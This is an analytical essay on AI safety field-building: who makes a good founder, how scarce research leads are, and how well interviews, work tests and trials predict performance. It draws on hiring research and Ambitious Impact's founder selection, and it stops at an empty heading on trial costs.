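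Oliver Habryka, the commenter who had disputed Kidd's account of MATS, worried about founders with uneven skills. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum where Kidd posted. Habryka agreed that more people should found organizations, but he thought that leaders of organizations with no market to correct them need "their own strategic map of the situation". He wanted founders to show they have one by writing and publishing their ideas, or at least to spend a substantial period learning from someone who does.

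Habryka thought three organizations had suffered without such leaders. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a community that many AI safety workers came from, had gone many years without a leader with research experience. In his view, Coefficient Giving had made serious mistakes in building that community because it didn't understand AI well enough. He thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost none of its staff were great researchers, which made it hard for them to steer the program.

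Kidd was not persuaded that the Centre for Effective Altruism's record showed a researcher should have led it. He also thought Coefficient Giving was a poor example of an organization without researchers, because Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and others had done some of the best research on AI risk there.

They also disagreed about which founders to count. Habryka's central examples were the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, whose companies build the technology that AI safety organizations worry about. His next example was Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies. Kidd's examples included Redwood Research, METR, GovAI, Apollo Research and BlueDot. He said he knew of only two startups from the AI safety field that sold training data or environments, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Habryka replied that this business had only recently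 become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two.

Kidd was particularly excited about organizations that Halcyon Futures had helped to launch, such as Goodfire and Transluce. Habryka was much more pessimistic about them. He suggested a bet on how the organizations would look in five years, judged by a small panel that he and Kidd both trusted. The panel's verdict would be better evidence than anything either of them had offered so far.

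Kidd's and Habryka's examples can't settle the question, partly because some fit both views. Kidd named several successful founders who do a lot of research, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, Beth Barnes of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research. He saw this as a sign that the field rewards technical prestige over building things. Habryka could equally cite them as evidence that good founders understand the research. Neither of them counted researchers whose organizations had failed.

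Kidd and Habryka both wanted founders to expose their plans to criticism, so their practical disagreement is narrower than it looks. Kidd suggested that founders write a one-page pitch or an account of how the organization would reduce risk, then circulate it among friends, founder networks or forum readers. He didn't think founders in general needed to publish original research. Habryka wanted a record of the founder's thinking.

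A published record is harder to fake than a plan, because Ben could borrow a good plan from a friend but not three years of essays in which he changed his mind twice for good reasons. This test also favors people who have spare time and enjoy writing, and someone who spent those three years managing fifteen people at a hospital may have had neither the time nor the interest. One reader asked Habryka how anyone should identify good strategic thinking, since people seemed to judge it by fuzzy standards. Published writing gives selectors more to judge, but they may still disagree about whether it is good.

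Habryka also warned that raising standards as more people apply is not enough. Rejected applicants may feel the field owes them something, and some will learn to imitate whatever selectors reward. Kidd replied that MATS had raised its standards for years without feeling much pressure from rejected applicants. But if founding becomes prestigious, programs should expect more applicants who mainly want to be founders.

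Other readers suggested that an organization's founders could cover the required skills between them. One was happy for people with little AI safety experience to found organizations with someone who had it, but struggled to think of any organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another asked whether Apollo Research had such a co-founder when it started.

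### The case for generalists

In spring 2026, Constellation and Kairos, an organization that supports AI safety groups at universities, argued that the field was short of generalists, meaning people who can run programs, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organizations. They based this on two years of running talent programs, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

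Kairos and Constellation estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while about seven fellowships for other work would train around 300. Research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs could attract hundreds of applicants, but often only zero to five met the basic requirements. The two organizations said that generalists were harder to find than researchers, but did not claim that they were more valuable.

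These are partly the impressions of people promoting a program they were launching, the Generator Residency, in which 15 to 30 generalists would each propose and run a project over three months. The shortage also depends on what employers count as a basic requirement. If they insist on a good knowledge of AI safety for jobs that don't need it, they will reject many people who could do those jobs well.

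Kairos and Constellation distinguished two kinds of operational work. Organizations can usually hire lawyers, accountants and human resources staff from outside the field, but program managers and people who develop talent need to understand AI safety because they have to notice which opportunities matter. The same reasoning applies to founders, who decide which opportunities to pursue more often than anyone else.

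A shortage of generalists hurts Ana as well as Ben. If she founds a research group and expects to hire a manager later, she will compete with every other organization for very few candidates.

It is less clear that the field is short of founders, because nobody has published solid figures on how many potential founders there are. The field may instead lack programs to support them. But Ben usually needs credibility to join an incubator or win a first grant, and people in AI safety mostly earn it through research fellowships. Some of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. With one unremarkable paper, Ben would probably be rejected and miss the introductions to funders that a fellowship could have given him. Ana would get in, and a funder looking for founders two years later would already know her.

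This filter also distorts the evidence. If mostly researchers get the chance to found organizations, most successful founders will be researchers, even if managers would have done equally well. Habryka's impression that the best organizations came from people who also wrote a lot could partly reflect who received support. It could also be right, and the filter could be keeping out people who would have built the wrong things. A funder can find out only by backing some people like Ben and judging their results by the same standards.

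### Where an organization needs technical depth

An organization that opens a new research direction needs a founder with technical depth. Suppose a group wants to find out whether a model can hide its goals during training, using a method nobody has tried. For the first year, most of the important decisions will be about research, such as whether a surprising result is real or whether to abandon the method. A founder who is mainly a manager could hire a scientist to make those decisions, but couldn't tell if the scientist was wrong. The scientist would effectively be doing the founder's job without the authority to change the plan. Experienced research leads are also scarce, so the manager might not find one. A technical founder who manages poorly could still ruin the group, but a partner or an early hire can take over recruitment and budgets while the founder chooses the experiments.

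Groups that work within an established research direction can spread the technical work among more people. If Ben wanted to run safety tests using published methods, he could compare his team's results with published ones and ask outside researchers to review the team's work. He would still want a co-founder who knew the methods well, because AI companies change their models often and a test that worked last year may now measure the wrong thing.

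A training program can get much of its expertise from other people. Mentors teach the research, and a committee of specialists can help choose the mentors, as at MATS. But someone has to decide which specialists to trust. One of Kidd's critics complained that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the problems that mattered and replaced them with people working on easy but useless ones. Kidd said that the complaint referred to two mentors, that both did important research, and that the decision had been tough. A founder who knew nothing about the research could run an excellent course and still have no opinion on that dispute. The program would then train people for whatever work its advisers preferred.

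Policy organizations need a different kind of depth. A founder who has spent ten years in a legislature will know which official can change a draft law and when it is too late to try. She can ask a technical colleague whether a proposed test for dangerous models is feasible, but she needs to understand the answer well enough to notice if a compromise would let companies pass the test without making their models safer.

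An organization that provides payroll, office space or recruitment to other safety groups could do well under a founder with little technical knowledge. Its clients can tell whether their staff got paid on time and can leave if the service is bad. That gives the founder something close to the market feedback that Habryka says the rest of the field lacks. Ben could start an organization like this now, while Ana's four papers would do little to help her run one.

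## How many experienced research leads there are to draw on

An organization that opens a new research direction usually needs a *research lead* as a founder, meaning an experienced researcher who can set a direction and supervise others. Most research leads already run teams, where newcomers learn the work. Anyone who persuades a lead to start an organization should therefore know how scarce leads are and what happens to the researchers the lead leaves behind.

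### What employers say they lack

MATS held 23 interviews about hiring needs in late 2025. John Teichman conducted all of them, speaking to people at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, for-profit safety organizations and government bodies. MATS chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and most of the interviews concerned technical research.

Teichman concluded that technical organizations were short of people who could supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organization that can afford ten new researchers may be able to supervise only three. It then hires only people who can work almost alone from the start, and rejects promising juniors who need a year of guidance. Some large organizations instead had spare supervisors but internal limits on headcount.

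Because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships helped because they let employers watch people for longer. But some interviewees said that three months was often too short to tell truly independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. That is a serious gap for anyone choosing founders, who won't have a supervisor at all. (Other interviewees wanted shorter trials, of four weeks, so that they could see more people.)

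BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar shortage. Hiring managers in research, policy and communications most wanted people who could lead work independently and cared about AI risk. Their ideal research lead was a recognized expert who had taken high-quality research from a first question to publication and had asked questions that opened up new directions. Few people have worked on AI safety for five years or more, so hiring managers also considered people with strong records in other fields.

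Both organizations have a stake in the answer, since MATS trains researchers and asked for donations at the end of its report, and BlueDot recommended its own course as the way into the field. Employers in most fields would also say they want experienced people who need no training. Neither set of interviews includes stronger evidence, such as vacancies that stay open for months or salaries that rise faster for leads than for juniors. Still, the supervision explanation is more specific than a general complaint about hiring, and it fits the fact that organizations with money turn away people they think are promising.

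At the time of the MATS interviews, employers mostly wanted Iterators, who run experiments within existing research directions. But most of the technical organizations expected Connectors, who open new directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. Experienced engineers were already getting more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite.

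When a reader asked how well MATS's previous report, from 2024, had held up, Teichman replied that nobody had formally checked, but he thought the three types still made sense and the emphasis had shifted. The forecast about Connectors therefore has no tested track record to support it. If the forecast is right, employers and incubators will increasingly compete for the same people, because Connectors are also the researchers who most often start organizations.

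### Counting the people

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the best public headcount, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organizations in September 2025. About 600 did technical work and 500 did other work, mainly policy, research and advocacy. In 2022, the figures were 300 and 100.

These numbers are rough. The author used an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. The technical list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. An academic commented that the count misses many people who work on safety without calling it that. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the count there was too high, because perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff counted worked on relevant topics.

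Nobody has counted research leads separately, but the list has 68 active technical groups, and most of them presumably have at least one person who sets the direction. If there were one lead for every five technical staff, there would be about 120 leads. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but it is unlikely to be in the thousands.

Many more people want to join the field than there are experienced research leads. Between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are expected to finish research programs in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed in September 2025. If 1,000 of them wanted a supervised research job and each lead could take on five, they would need 200 leads who supervise nobody else, which is probably more than the field has in total.

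Some of those fellows will become founders. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* (2026), a job advertisement, reports that MATS has trained over 527 researchers since 2021. Of those who finished before 2025, 80% still work on AI alignment and 10% have co-founded organizations. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS described that 10% more narrowly, as co-founders of "active AI safety startups". MATS had trained just over 450 people by then, including those from 2025, so 10% of the earlier group is at most about 45 co-founders, and they started fewer organizations than that if some of them founded together.

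The 10% figure shows that people can go from a fellowship to founding within a few years. It doesn't show how many had become research leads first, or how many would have founded something anyway. Some probably would have, because MATS picks ambitious people. But MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, the founder who runs the model-testing organization Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the program.

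New organizations also vary widely in how many jobs they create. Fifteen of the technical groups in the headcount started in 2024. By September 2025 they had 83 staff together, 44 of them at two organizations, Goodfire and Transluce. The median group had three people, including founders. Some of these groups were less than a year old and may have grown since, but a funder can't count on a new organization soon employing dozens of researchers.

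### When the field gains from a lead who founds

Dana, a hypothetical research lead, supervises five junior researchers at an existing organization. Each does one unit of useful work a year with her help but would do only 0.4 without it. Dana's own research adds another unit, so together they produce six units a year.

Dana leaves to start an organization and hires six researchers. Fundraising and payroll take half her research time, so her output falls to 0.5 units. Her six new researchers produce six units, while the five researchers she left behind now produce two. The total is 8.5, which looks like a gain of 2.5.

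Whether the field gains depends on where the six came from. If they would otherwise have found no work in AI safety, the field is 2.5 units better off. If they all left supervised jobs at other safety organizations, and those jobs stay empty, the field loses six units elsewhere and ends up 3.5 worse off. With these numbers, the field gains only if at least four of the six would not otherwise have worked in it.

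| What Dana does | Her research | New team | Old team | Lost elsewhere | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 | – |
| Founds, with six hires new to the field | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8.5 | +2.5 |
| Founds, with six hires from other safety teams | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Founds, with two hires new to the field | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Founds, with two new hires, and a colleague takes over her old team | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6.5 | +0.5 |

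The last two rows are the most realistic, because the median group from 2024 had three people. At that size, Dana's new organization adds less output than her old one loses, unless somebody can take over her team there. In the last row, a colleague supervises that team almost as well as she did, and each member produces 0.8. A funder should ask who would take over the team before approving a grant to someone like Dana.

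A small organization can also be worthwhile if it works on something more important. If each unit of work at Dana's new organization were worth twice as much as a unit at the old one, her two hires would contribute four and she would contribute one. With the two units from her old team, the total would be seven, a gain of one even if no one replaced her. This is the better reason for most research leads to found an organization. It also depends on whether the new direction matters more, which is the judgment experts find hardest to agree on.

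Delay makes founding less attractive. If Dana spent her first year raising money and hiring, she would produce nothing herself and the field would lose four units. Even in the best case, at 2.5 extra units a year, the field wouldn't recover that loss until well into the third year. Coefficient Giving thinks AI systems powerful enough to transform society could arrive within the next few years, so it has a good reason to decide on grants within weeks.

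Dana might also do more good by staying. Suppose her employer hired Ben, the manager from the hospital, to run projects and help her juniors with everything except the science. If that let her supervise eight people instead of five, she and her team would produce nine units, more than any row in the table. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* calls research managers a substantial bottleneck and says they often don't need to be great researchers themselves. Coefficient Giving also funds this kind of growth. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years to help Redwood Research expand.

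The example treats all junior researchers as equal. It also leaves out the chance that Dana's organization fails and the people her new team might train, some of whom could be leads in five years. A funder that expects AI safety to need researchers for decades should count these trainees, while one that expects powerful AI within three years probably shouldn't.

### Recruiting established researchers

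In summer 2026 Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant so far to Resolution, a nonprofit founded by a group of established research leads. Resolution looks for principled reasons to trust that an AI system will behave safely in situations its developers can't test. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and funds research. The founding team includes two others from the institute and four people from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks.

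Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with the other $52 million depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The condition on hiring is sensible because finding enough people who can do this research is harder than paying $160 million, and part of the money stays with the funder if Resolution can't find them.

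Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, equal to 6–13% of the technical staff in the 2025 headcount. Many of its first staff are moving together, which limits the damage Dana caused, because juniors who move with their research lead still have a supervisor. But it also means that some of Resolution's early staff are not new to the field. Timaeus had eight people in September 2025, and four of its staff are among Resolution's founders.

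Resolution's founders acknowledge that the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is already one of the limits on how much money the field can spend, and that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people. They also don't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Most of their hires will come from Dana's "other safety teams" row, unless they attract theorists who have never worked on safety. They hope to, and Irving's reputation should help.

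Resolution will have a handful of research directors who report to Irving, each with considerable freedom over a research area and its hiring. A director gets much of a founder's control without having to raise money or set up payroll, so someone like Dana might keep the half unit of research that she lost by founding an organization. But she would depend on Irving's judgment and on an organization with a single funder.

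Jacob Tsimerman's new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Coefficient Giving also funds, draws on people from outside AI safety. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal in July 2026, then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with engineers and researchers who develop the most advanced models.

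Many mathematics professors already know how to choose problems and supervise students. AI safety loses nothing when they leave their usual research for a semester, which is true of few other potential leads. But they lack knowledge of the AI safety problem. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes Tsimerman's plan to teach them existing theories quickly, through seminars and working groups like those of a university department. The first full semester begins in January 2027, so nobody knows yet how many will keep working on AI safety when they go home.

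Other senior academics have made similar moves. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan started RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do it. They hope to give AI safety the kind of precise definitions and guarantees that cryptography has. These cases show that famous researchers will found safety organizations when somebody pays for them. They give little evidence about whether less famous researchers could raise the money or how well any of these founders will run an organization.

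Kalai comes from the staff of leading AI companies, the group Coefficient Giving is most eager to recruit. That group is small. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had about 85 technical safety staff combined in the 2025 headcount, although a commenter thought Google DeepMind had more than 40, not the 30 listed. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

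Research leads who leave these companies may also give up work that has no equivalent at a nonprofit. Teichman's interviewees said that putting safety research into a company's products means making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and that nobody can study this from outside. Leads whose research could be done anywhere give up less, and they gain the freedom to publish bad news. Resolution's founders chose independence partly because they might find that alignment is very hard, and it is easier "to be loud from the outside".

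The companies also recruit senior people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new Anthropic residency that pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. A potential founder may therefore have to choose between an incubator with uncertain funding and a well-paid residency with access to the best models.

### Is there a shortage of founders?

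Many people in AI safety believe the field lacks founders. 80,000 Hours says so, and Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. But nobody had published solid evidence of a founder shortage by spring 2026. There were only guesses about how many AI safety organizations start each year, how many survive and how many do any good. No incubator had publicly reported that it couldn't find enough promising founders.

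Several of the claims also draw on the same person, Ryan Kidd of MATS. The 80,000 Hours article grew out of a conversation with him, and he gave Teichman guidance on the interviews. He also made the case himself in *AI safety undervalues founders*, where he describes his arguments as "hot takes" with less support than he would like. Kidd is well informed and could still be right, but the three publications shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

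Since 2010, the number of technical organizations has grown by about 24% a year and their staff by about 21%, so the average organization has, if anything, become slightly smaller. That is some reason to doubt that founders are much scarcer than researchers. However, the field could still have plenty of people who can start a three-person group and very few who can build an organization of 50.

A shortage of leaders can also be hard to see. When a director leaves and nobody suitable applies, a researcher may take over out of duty. This fills the vacancy, but the field loses a researcher. Funders could provide better evidence by publishing how many projects they wanted to fund but couldn't find a founder for, and how many capable founders they turned away for lack of money or a good idea.

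Hobbhahn made the best-known early case for more organizations in 2023, soon after he started Apollo, and admitted that this made him biased. He guessed from Apollo's first hiring round and the rejections he saw elsewhere that 2 to 20 times as many people could contribute to AI safety as there were places for them. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month, and the higher figure covered people who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. He thought new organizations had minimal downside because most of their staff would otherwise do no safety work.

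That is the best row in Dana's table, and it reasonably described many rejected applicants. It is less informative about the founder. Hobbhahn's response to the shortage of leads was that people can learn to lead by doing it. He knew researchers with no leadership experience whom he would trust to run a program for three to ten people, and he suggested they could spend the first year repeating or extending other people's work. He wanted funders to give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 each for a year to try. A junior founder like that leaves no team behind, so the field risks much less than when Dana becomes a founder.

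Apollo had 19 staff two years later, which supports his view, but it is only one case, and he was well placed to succeed. The larger change since 2023 is in the work juniors are needed for. Repeating published experiments was a good way to learn when it had to be done by hand. Resolution's founders now consider automated experiments feasible and are building their organization around them. If AI agents do most of the execution, founding becomes easier for a lead, who needs fewer staff and leaves fewer people stranded. But a junior group that spends its first year on replications will be competing with software, and its members will have fewer chances to develop the judgment they need to become leads.

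## Work trials and other selection tests

The employers MATS interviewed most trusted candidates they had already worked with. A founder program can't work with hundreds of strangers before choosing among them, so it has to rely on interviews, tests or short trials. Psychologists have studied such methods for decades by comparing people's scores with their job performance. Almost all of this research is about employees, but it is the best evidence on which kinds of test are worth a program's time.

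### What hiring research has found

In 1998, the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarized how well common hiring methods predict job performance, and their figures became the standard reference. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised most of those figures downward.

| Method | What the candidate does | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 |
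|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | Answers planned, job-related questions, which interviewers score in a consistent way | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | Answers questions about the subject of the job | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | Does a small piece of the job | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General ability test | Solves reasoning problems | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Assessment center | Takes part in several simulated work exercises, mostly for management jobs | 0.37 | 0.29 |
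| Unstructured interview | Has an open conversation | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | Lists past jobs | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The methods that predicted best are mostly specific to the job. Years of experience predicted almost nothing, so programs learn little by counting them on a CV.

### Why the estimates fell

Much of the fall comes from a dispute about range restriction. If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score, the hires' scores are only 60% as spread out as those of all applicants. Psychologists who can follow up only the hires would therefore raise the correlation they observe by about 67%.

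That correction is reasonable for a *predictive* study, in which researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. But about 80% of the studies in these reviews are *concurrent*, in which researchers gave a new test to people who already had the job. The employer had chosen those people in some other way, perhaps by interview. Unless the old method closely resembled the new test, employees' scores would vary nearly as much as applicants', and the right correction would usually be less than 10%. Earlier reviewers had applied large corrections from predictive studies to all the studies. Sackett and his co-authors, who admitted making the same mistake, removed the corrections they couldn't justify.

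This explains most of the fall for ability tests and unstructured interviews, but not for work samples. The old figure for work samples came from a review that predated modern methods of combining studies, and a newer analysis of 54 studies found a weaker link. The old figure for experience measured whether people who had been in a job longer did it better, which is little help in judging a new applicant.

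In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected to leaving concurrent studies uncorrected and described conditions in which range restriction would matter a lot. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, accepted that such conditions exist but considered them rare. For range restriction to matter that much, the new test would have to correlate above 0.7 with the employer's previous selection method, and the employer must have hired no more than a tenth of applicants.

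The critics are right that making no correction is also an assumption, and omitting it probably makes the validity estimates slightly too low. But when Sackett and colleagues applied the largest correction they found plausible, the estimates rose only to 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.34 for ability tests. The dispute matters most to a program considering an ability test, because if the old corrections were right, such a test could be about as good as a structured interview. More recent data make that less likely. In 113 studies from this century, ability tests had an average validity of only 0.23, even after a correction for range restriction.

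### What a better test is worth

If a program takes the top 10% of its applicants by test score, and scores follow a bell curve, the people it takes will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying this by the test's validity gives their expected performance:

expected performance = validity × average score of the people selected

With a structured interview, expected performance is 0.42 × 1.75, or 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant, which would beat about 77% of applicants. With an unstructured interview, it is 0.19 × 1.75, or 0.33 standard deviations above the average, which would beat about 63%.

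The hypothetical program with 200 applicants and 20 places would get two successful founders by choosing at random, about three with unstructured interviews, and between five and six with structured ones. If the figures for employees held for founders, the program could gain two successful founders just by planning its interview questions and agreeing in advance how to score the answers.

These figures are averages, and results vary widely between employers. Structured interviews have a validity below 0.18 in about a tenth of settings and above 0.66 in another tenth. Sackett and colleagues think part of the variation reflects how carefully employers design their tests. A program that writes its questions carelessly may do no better than it would with an informal conversation.

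### How far the figures apply to founders

Most of the studies compared test scores with ratings from supervisors, which founders don't have. A founder's results also depend more on luck, funders and the original idea than an employee's do. Any test is therefore probably less valid for founders than the table suggests. The accelerator judges' scores, for example, correlated with later revenue at only about 0.2.

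The table also has no figure for work trials. Schmidt and Hunter gave "job tryouts" a validity of 0.44, but Sackett and colleagues set this figure aside because it came from a 1972 technical report on the petroleum industry and they could find no details of how it was calculated. AI safety employers may well be right to trust what they learn from working with someone, but there is no reliable average for how well work trials predict job performance.

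Of the selection methods with good data, work samples are the most similar to work trials. A trial is longer, so assessors see more, but they also have more time to grow fond of a candidate or start helping them. A trial should therefore have the features that make a structured interview useful, with similar work for every candidate and criteria that the assessors agree on beforehand.

### Ambitious Impact's five stages

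Ambitious Impact, a nonprofit that has helped launch about 50 charities, has more experience of testing would-be nonprofit founders than any AI safety incubator. It works mainly on global health and animal welfare. Its founder program still has the organization's old name, Charity Entrepreneurship, and applicants go through five stages:

1. a written form with a CV, multiple-choice questions and two short answers (about 30 minutes)
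2. a test task in which applicants compare their own best career options using a method that staff provide (3 hours)
3. a recorded interview with general and situational questions (30 minutes)
4. a second test task, with one to three prompts on skills that staff believe matter most in founding (3 hours)
5. a live interview about how the applicant behaves, handles evidence and thinks about impact (1 hour)

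Staff hide applicants' identities where they can. A bad reference, or signs that someone is hard to work with, can be enough to eliminate a finalist. The closest thing to a trial comes after admission, in an eight-week program where participants work with possible co-founders.

This order puts the stages that take the least time first and saves the live interview for the few people who remain. In 2019, the program instead held the live interview right after the form. Charity Entrepreneurship (2019) estimated that staff spent 213 hours on that year's 145 applicants, more than half of it on interviews. They accepted 17 people, 13 of whom took part. The applicants spent about 585 hours in total, but 64% of them spent only about an hour each because they went no further than the form.

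Completing every stage was supposed to take about 13 hours, but one applicant commented that the second task alone took nearly eight and that preparing for the first interview took three to five. Applicants who badly want a place will exceed the suggested time, so unless staff enforce a limit, they will partly be measuring how much free time each applicant had.

Acceptance rates can make this kind of selection look stricter than it is. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Who underrates their likelihood of success. Why applying is worthwhile* (2022) put the number of applicants at about 3,000 but described roughly 80% of applications as speculative. If a program admitted 30 people from such a pool, its acceptance rate would be 1% overall but 5% among the roughly 600 serious applicants.

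A task can also reward familiarity with a particular community. In Ambitious Impact's 2024 *AMA with AIM's Director of Recruitment and MHI co-founder*, the recruitment director guessed that the process slightly favors people from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find the most effective ways to do good. These applicants are more used to tasks such as building a weighted factor model, a table that scores options on several criteria, weighting some more than others. In 2019, 30% of applicants reported little or no familiarity with effective altruism, and the program accepted none of them. Some may have lacked the judgment it wanted, but others may never have seen such a table. An AI safety program that asks for a theory of change could make the same mistake with Ben, and could avoid it by giving every applicant a worked example first.

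### Whether the scores predicted results

Charity Entrepreneurship's application page describes the process as "highly predictive" of the potential to start a high-impact charity, but gives no figures. Joey Savoie, who co-founded and runs Ambitious Impact, wrote in *Tips for people considering starting new incubators* (2023) that the top 20% of founders typically produce most of the impact and that vetting had predicted who they would be "fairly accurately". In the comments, someone replying on the organization's behalf put the correlation between its vetting and charities' outcomes two years later at about 0.7.

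A correlation of 0.7 would be extraordinary, because outcomes can be measured only for founders the program admitted. If it had admitted the top tenth of applicants by score, a correlation of 0.7 within that group would imply about 0.92 across all applicants, more than twice the average for structured interviews. Chance could explain part of the result. If the figure came from 20 charities, for example, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

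The result would also look too good if the people who judged the charities knew the founders' scores, or if staff gave the founders they rated highest better ideas and more help. The reply did not include how many charities were involved, how staff measured outcomes or who judged the charities. The claim is encouraging because few programs have tried this comparison, but other incubators might not achieve 0.7 by copying the five stages.

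The 2019 report gives more detail, though not about success. Interview scores correlated with acceptance at about 0.59 and test task scores at about 0.47. These correlations are not evidence of validity, because staff used the scores to decide whom to accept. The correlations between stages are more useful. The two interviews correlated at 0.62 and the two tasks at 0.33, but interviews and tasks correlated at only about 0.2.

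Charity Entrepreneurship suggests that interviews and tasks measured different abilities. The tasks may also just have been noisy, since they didn't agree closely with each other either. If both methods have some validity, combining them improves prediction. Two tests that each have a validity of 0.3 would reach 0.39 together if they correlated at 0.2, but only 0.33 if they correlated at 0.62. A program with one good interview would usually gain more from adding a task than from adding another interview.

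Ambitious Impact's experience is also relevant to the choice between Ana and Ben. In *AMA with Ambitious Impact's Co-founder & CEO Joey Savoie*, Savoie (2025) said he would definitely take an entrepreneur with no research skills over a researcher with no entrepreneurial skills. He reported that academics had struggled in the program while entrepreneurs had done very well. He also said he had once overvalued experience in a charity's field and undervalued hard work. But most of his founders choose an idea that Ambitious Impact's researchers have already studied in depth. A founder who has to work out which AI safety problem to tackle needs more of Ana's skills than they do.

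Deciding what counts as a good outcome is also hard. The program rejected its future recruitment director in 2021, then accepted him in 2022. He co-founded a charity that trained health workers in Ghana, and closed it in 2024 after concluding that it was unlikely to do as much good per dollar as other options. If success were measured by whether a charity survives, selecting him would look like a mistake, even though closing the charity showed the kind of judgment that an AI safety funder wants.

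### Longer observation and four-week trials

Some of MATS's interviewees wanted to watch candidates for longer than a three-month fellowship allows. Others wanted four-week trials, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people, though the candidates would finish less research.

The requests for longer observation and for shorter trials are compatible because they address different problems. Longer observation lets an employer see how independently a candidate works. In the first month, a candidate can do well by carrying out a supervisor's idea, and the employer learns more when that idea fails and the candidate has to find another. Shorter trials let employers test more people, including some they would otherwise have rejected on paper.

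Suppose a program can supervise 260 person-weeks of trial work a year and wants to choose five people. It could watch 20 people for 13 weeks each, or 65 people for four weeks each. If the long trial had a validity of 0.5 and the short one 0.35, the five people chosen would be a little over 0.6 standard deviations above average either way, because the short trial is less accurate but lets the program be much choosier. In practice, the 45 extra people would probably be weaker than the first 20, which favors the longer trial. The program could also combine the two by watching 40 people for four weeks and then keeping the best eight for another 12 weeks.

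The interviewees' estimate that supervisors could screen four or five times as many people also depends on supervisors taking on more people at once, because four weeks fit into 13 only about three times. Each candidate would then get less attention, which might make the trial less accurate.

Extending a work trial from one month to three won't show whether a candidate can work independently if a supervisor chooses the question and checks progress every week, because that help can hide a lack of independence the whole time. A program might learn more from a four-week trial in which the supervisor steps back after the second week.

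One commenter on Savoie's post recommended a one-month trial project for founders and would rule out anyone whose output was less than amazing. That is too strict for such a short trial, because a good founder can easily spend a month on a project that turns out to be a bad idea. An assessor should care more about how soon the founder noticed than about the output.

### What a trial can sample

A work trial of a few weeks is long enough to see how quickly a candidate works and which tasks they decide to drop. Assessors can also test how the candidate takes criticism by raising a serious objection halfway through and checking whether the plan changes.

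But candidates know that someone is watching. Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, what a person can do when trying as hard as possible, from *typical performance*, what they do over a long period. In Sackett and colleagues' example of maximum performance, from US Army research in the 1980s, soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer with a checklist watched. Most soldiers would try hard for the length of such a test. A founder has to keep working in the second year, even when a grant has fallen through and nobody is checking, and a four-week trial can't show whether a candidate will.

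A trial also can't show whether someone could manage 20 people, but it can show a small part of that skill if the candidate has someone to manage. If a program gave Ana a freelance programmer whose code was poor, she might again rewrite it at night instead of giving honest feedback, and assessors could see her rewrites in the record of changes. Still, giving one freelancer honest feedback is much easier than running a team of 20, where most problems reach the founder secondhand.

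Past behavior is better evidence on both points. Ben spent years building a team of fifteen, so his former staff know more about his management than any assessor could learn in a month. A program should call several of them, including some he didn't suggest, and use the trial for things they can't judge, such as how he thinks about AI risk.

### Who can afford a trial

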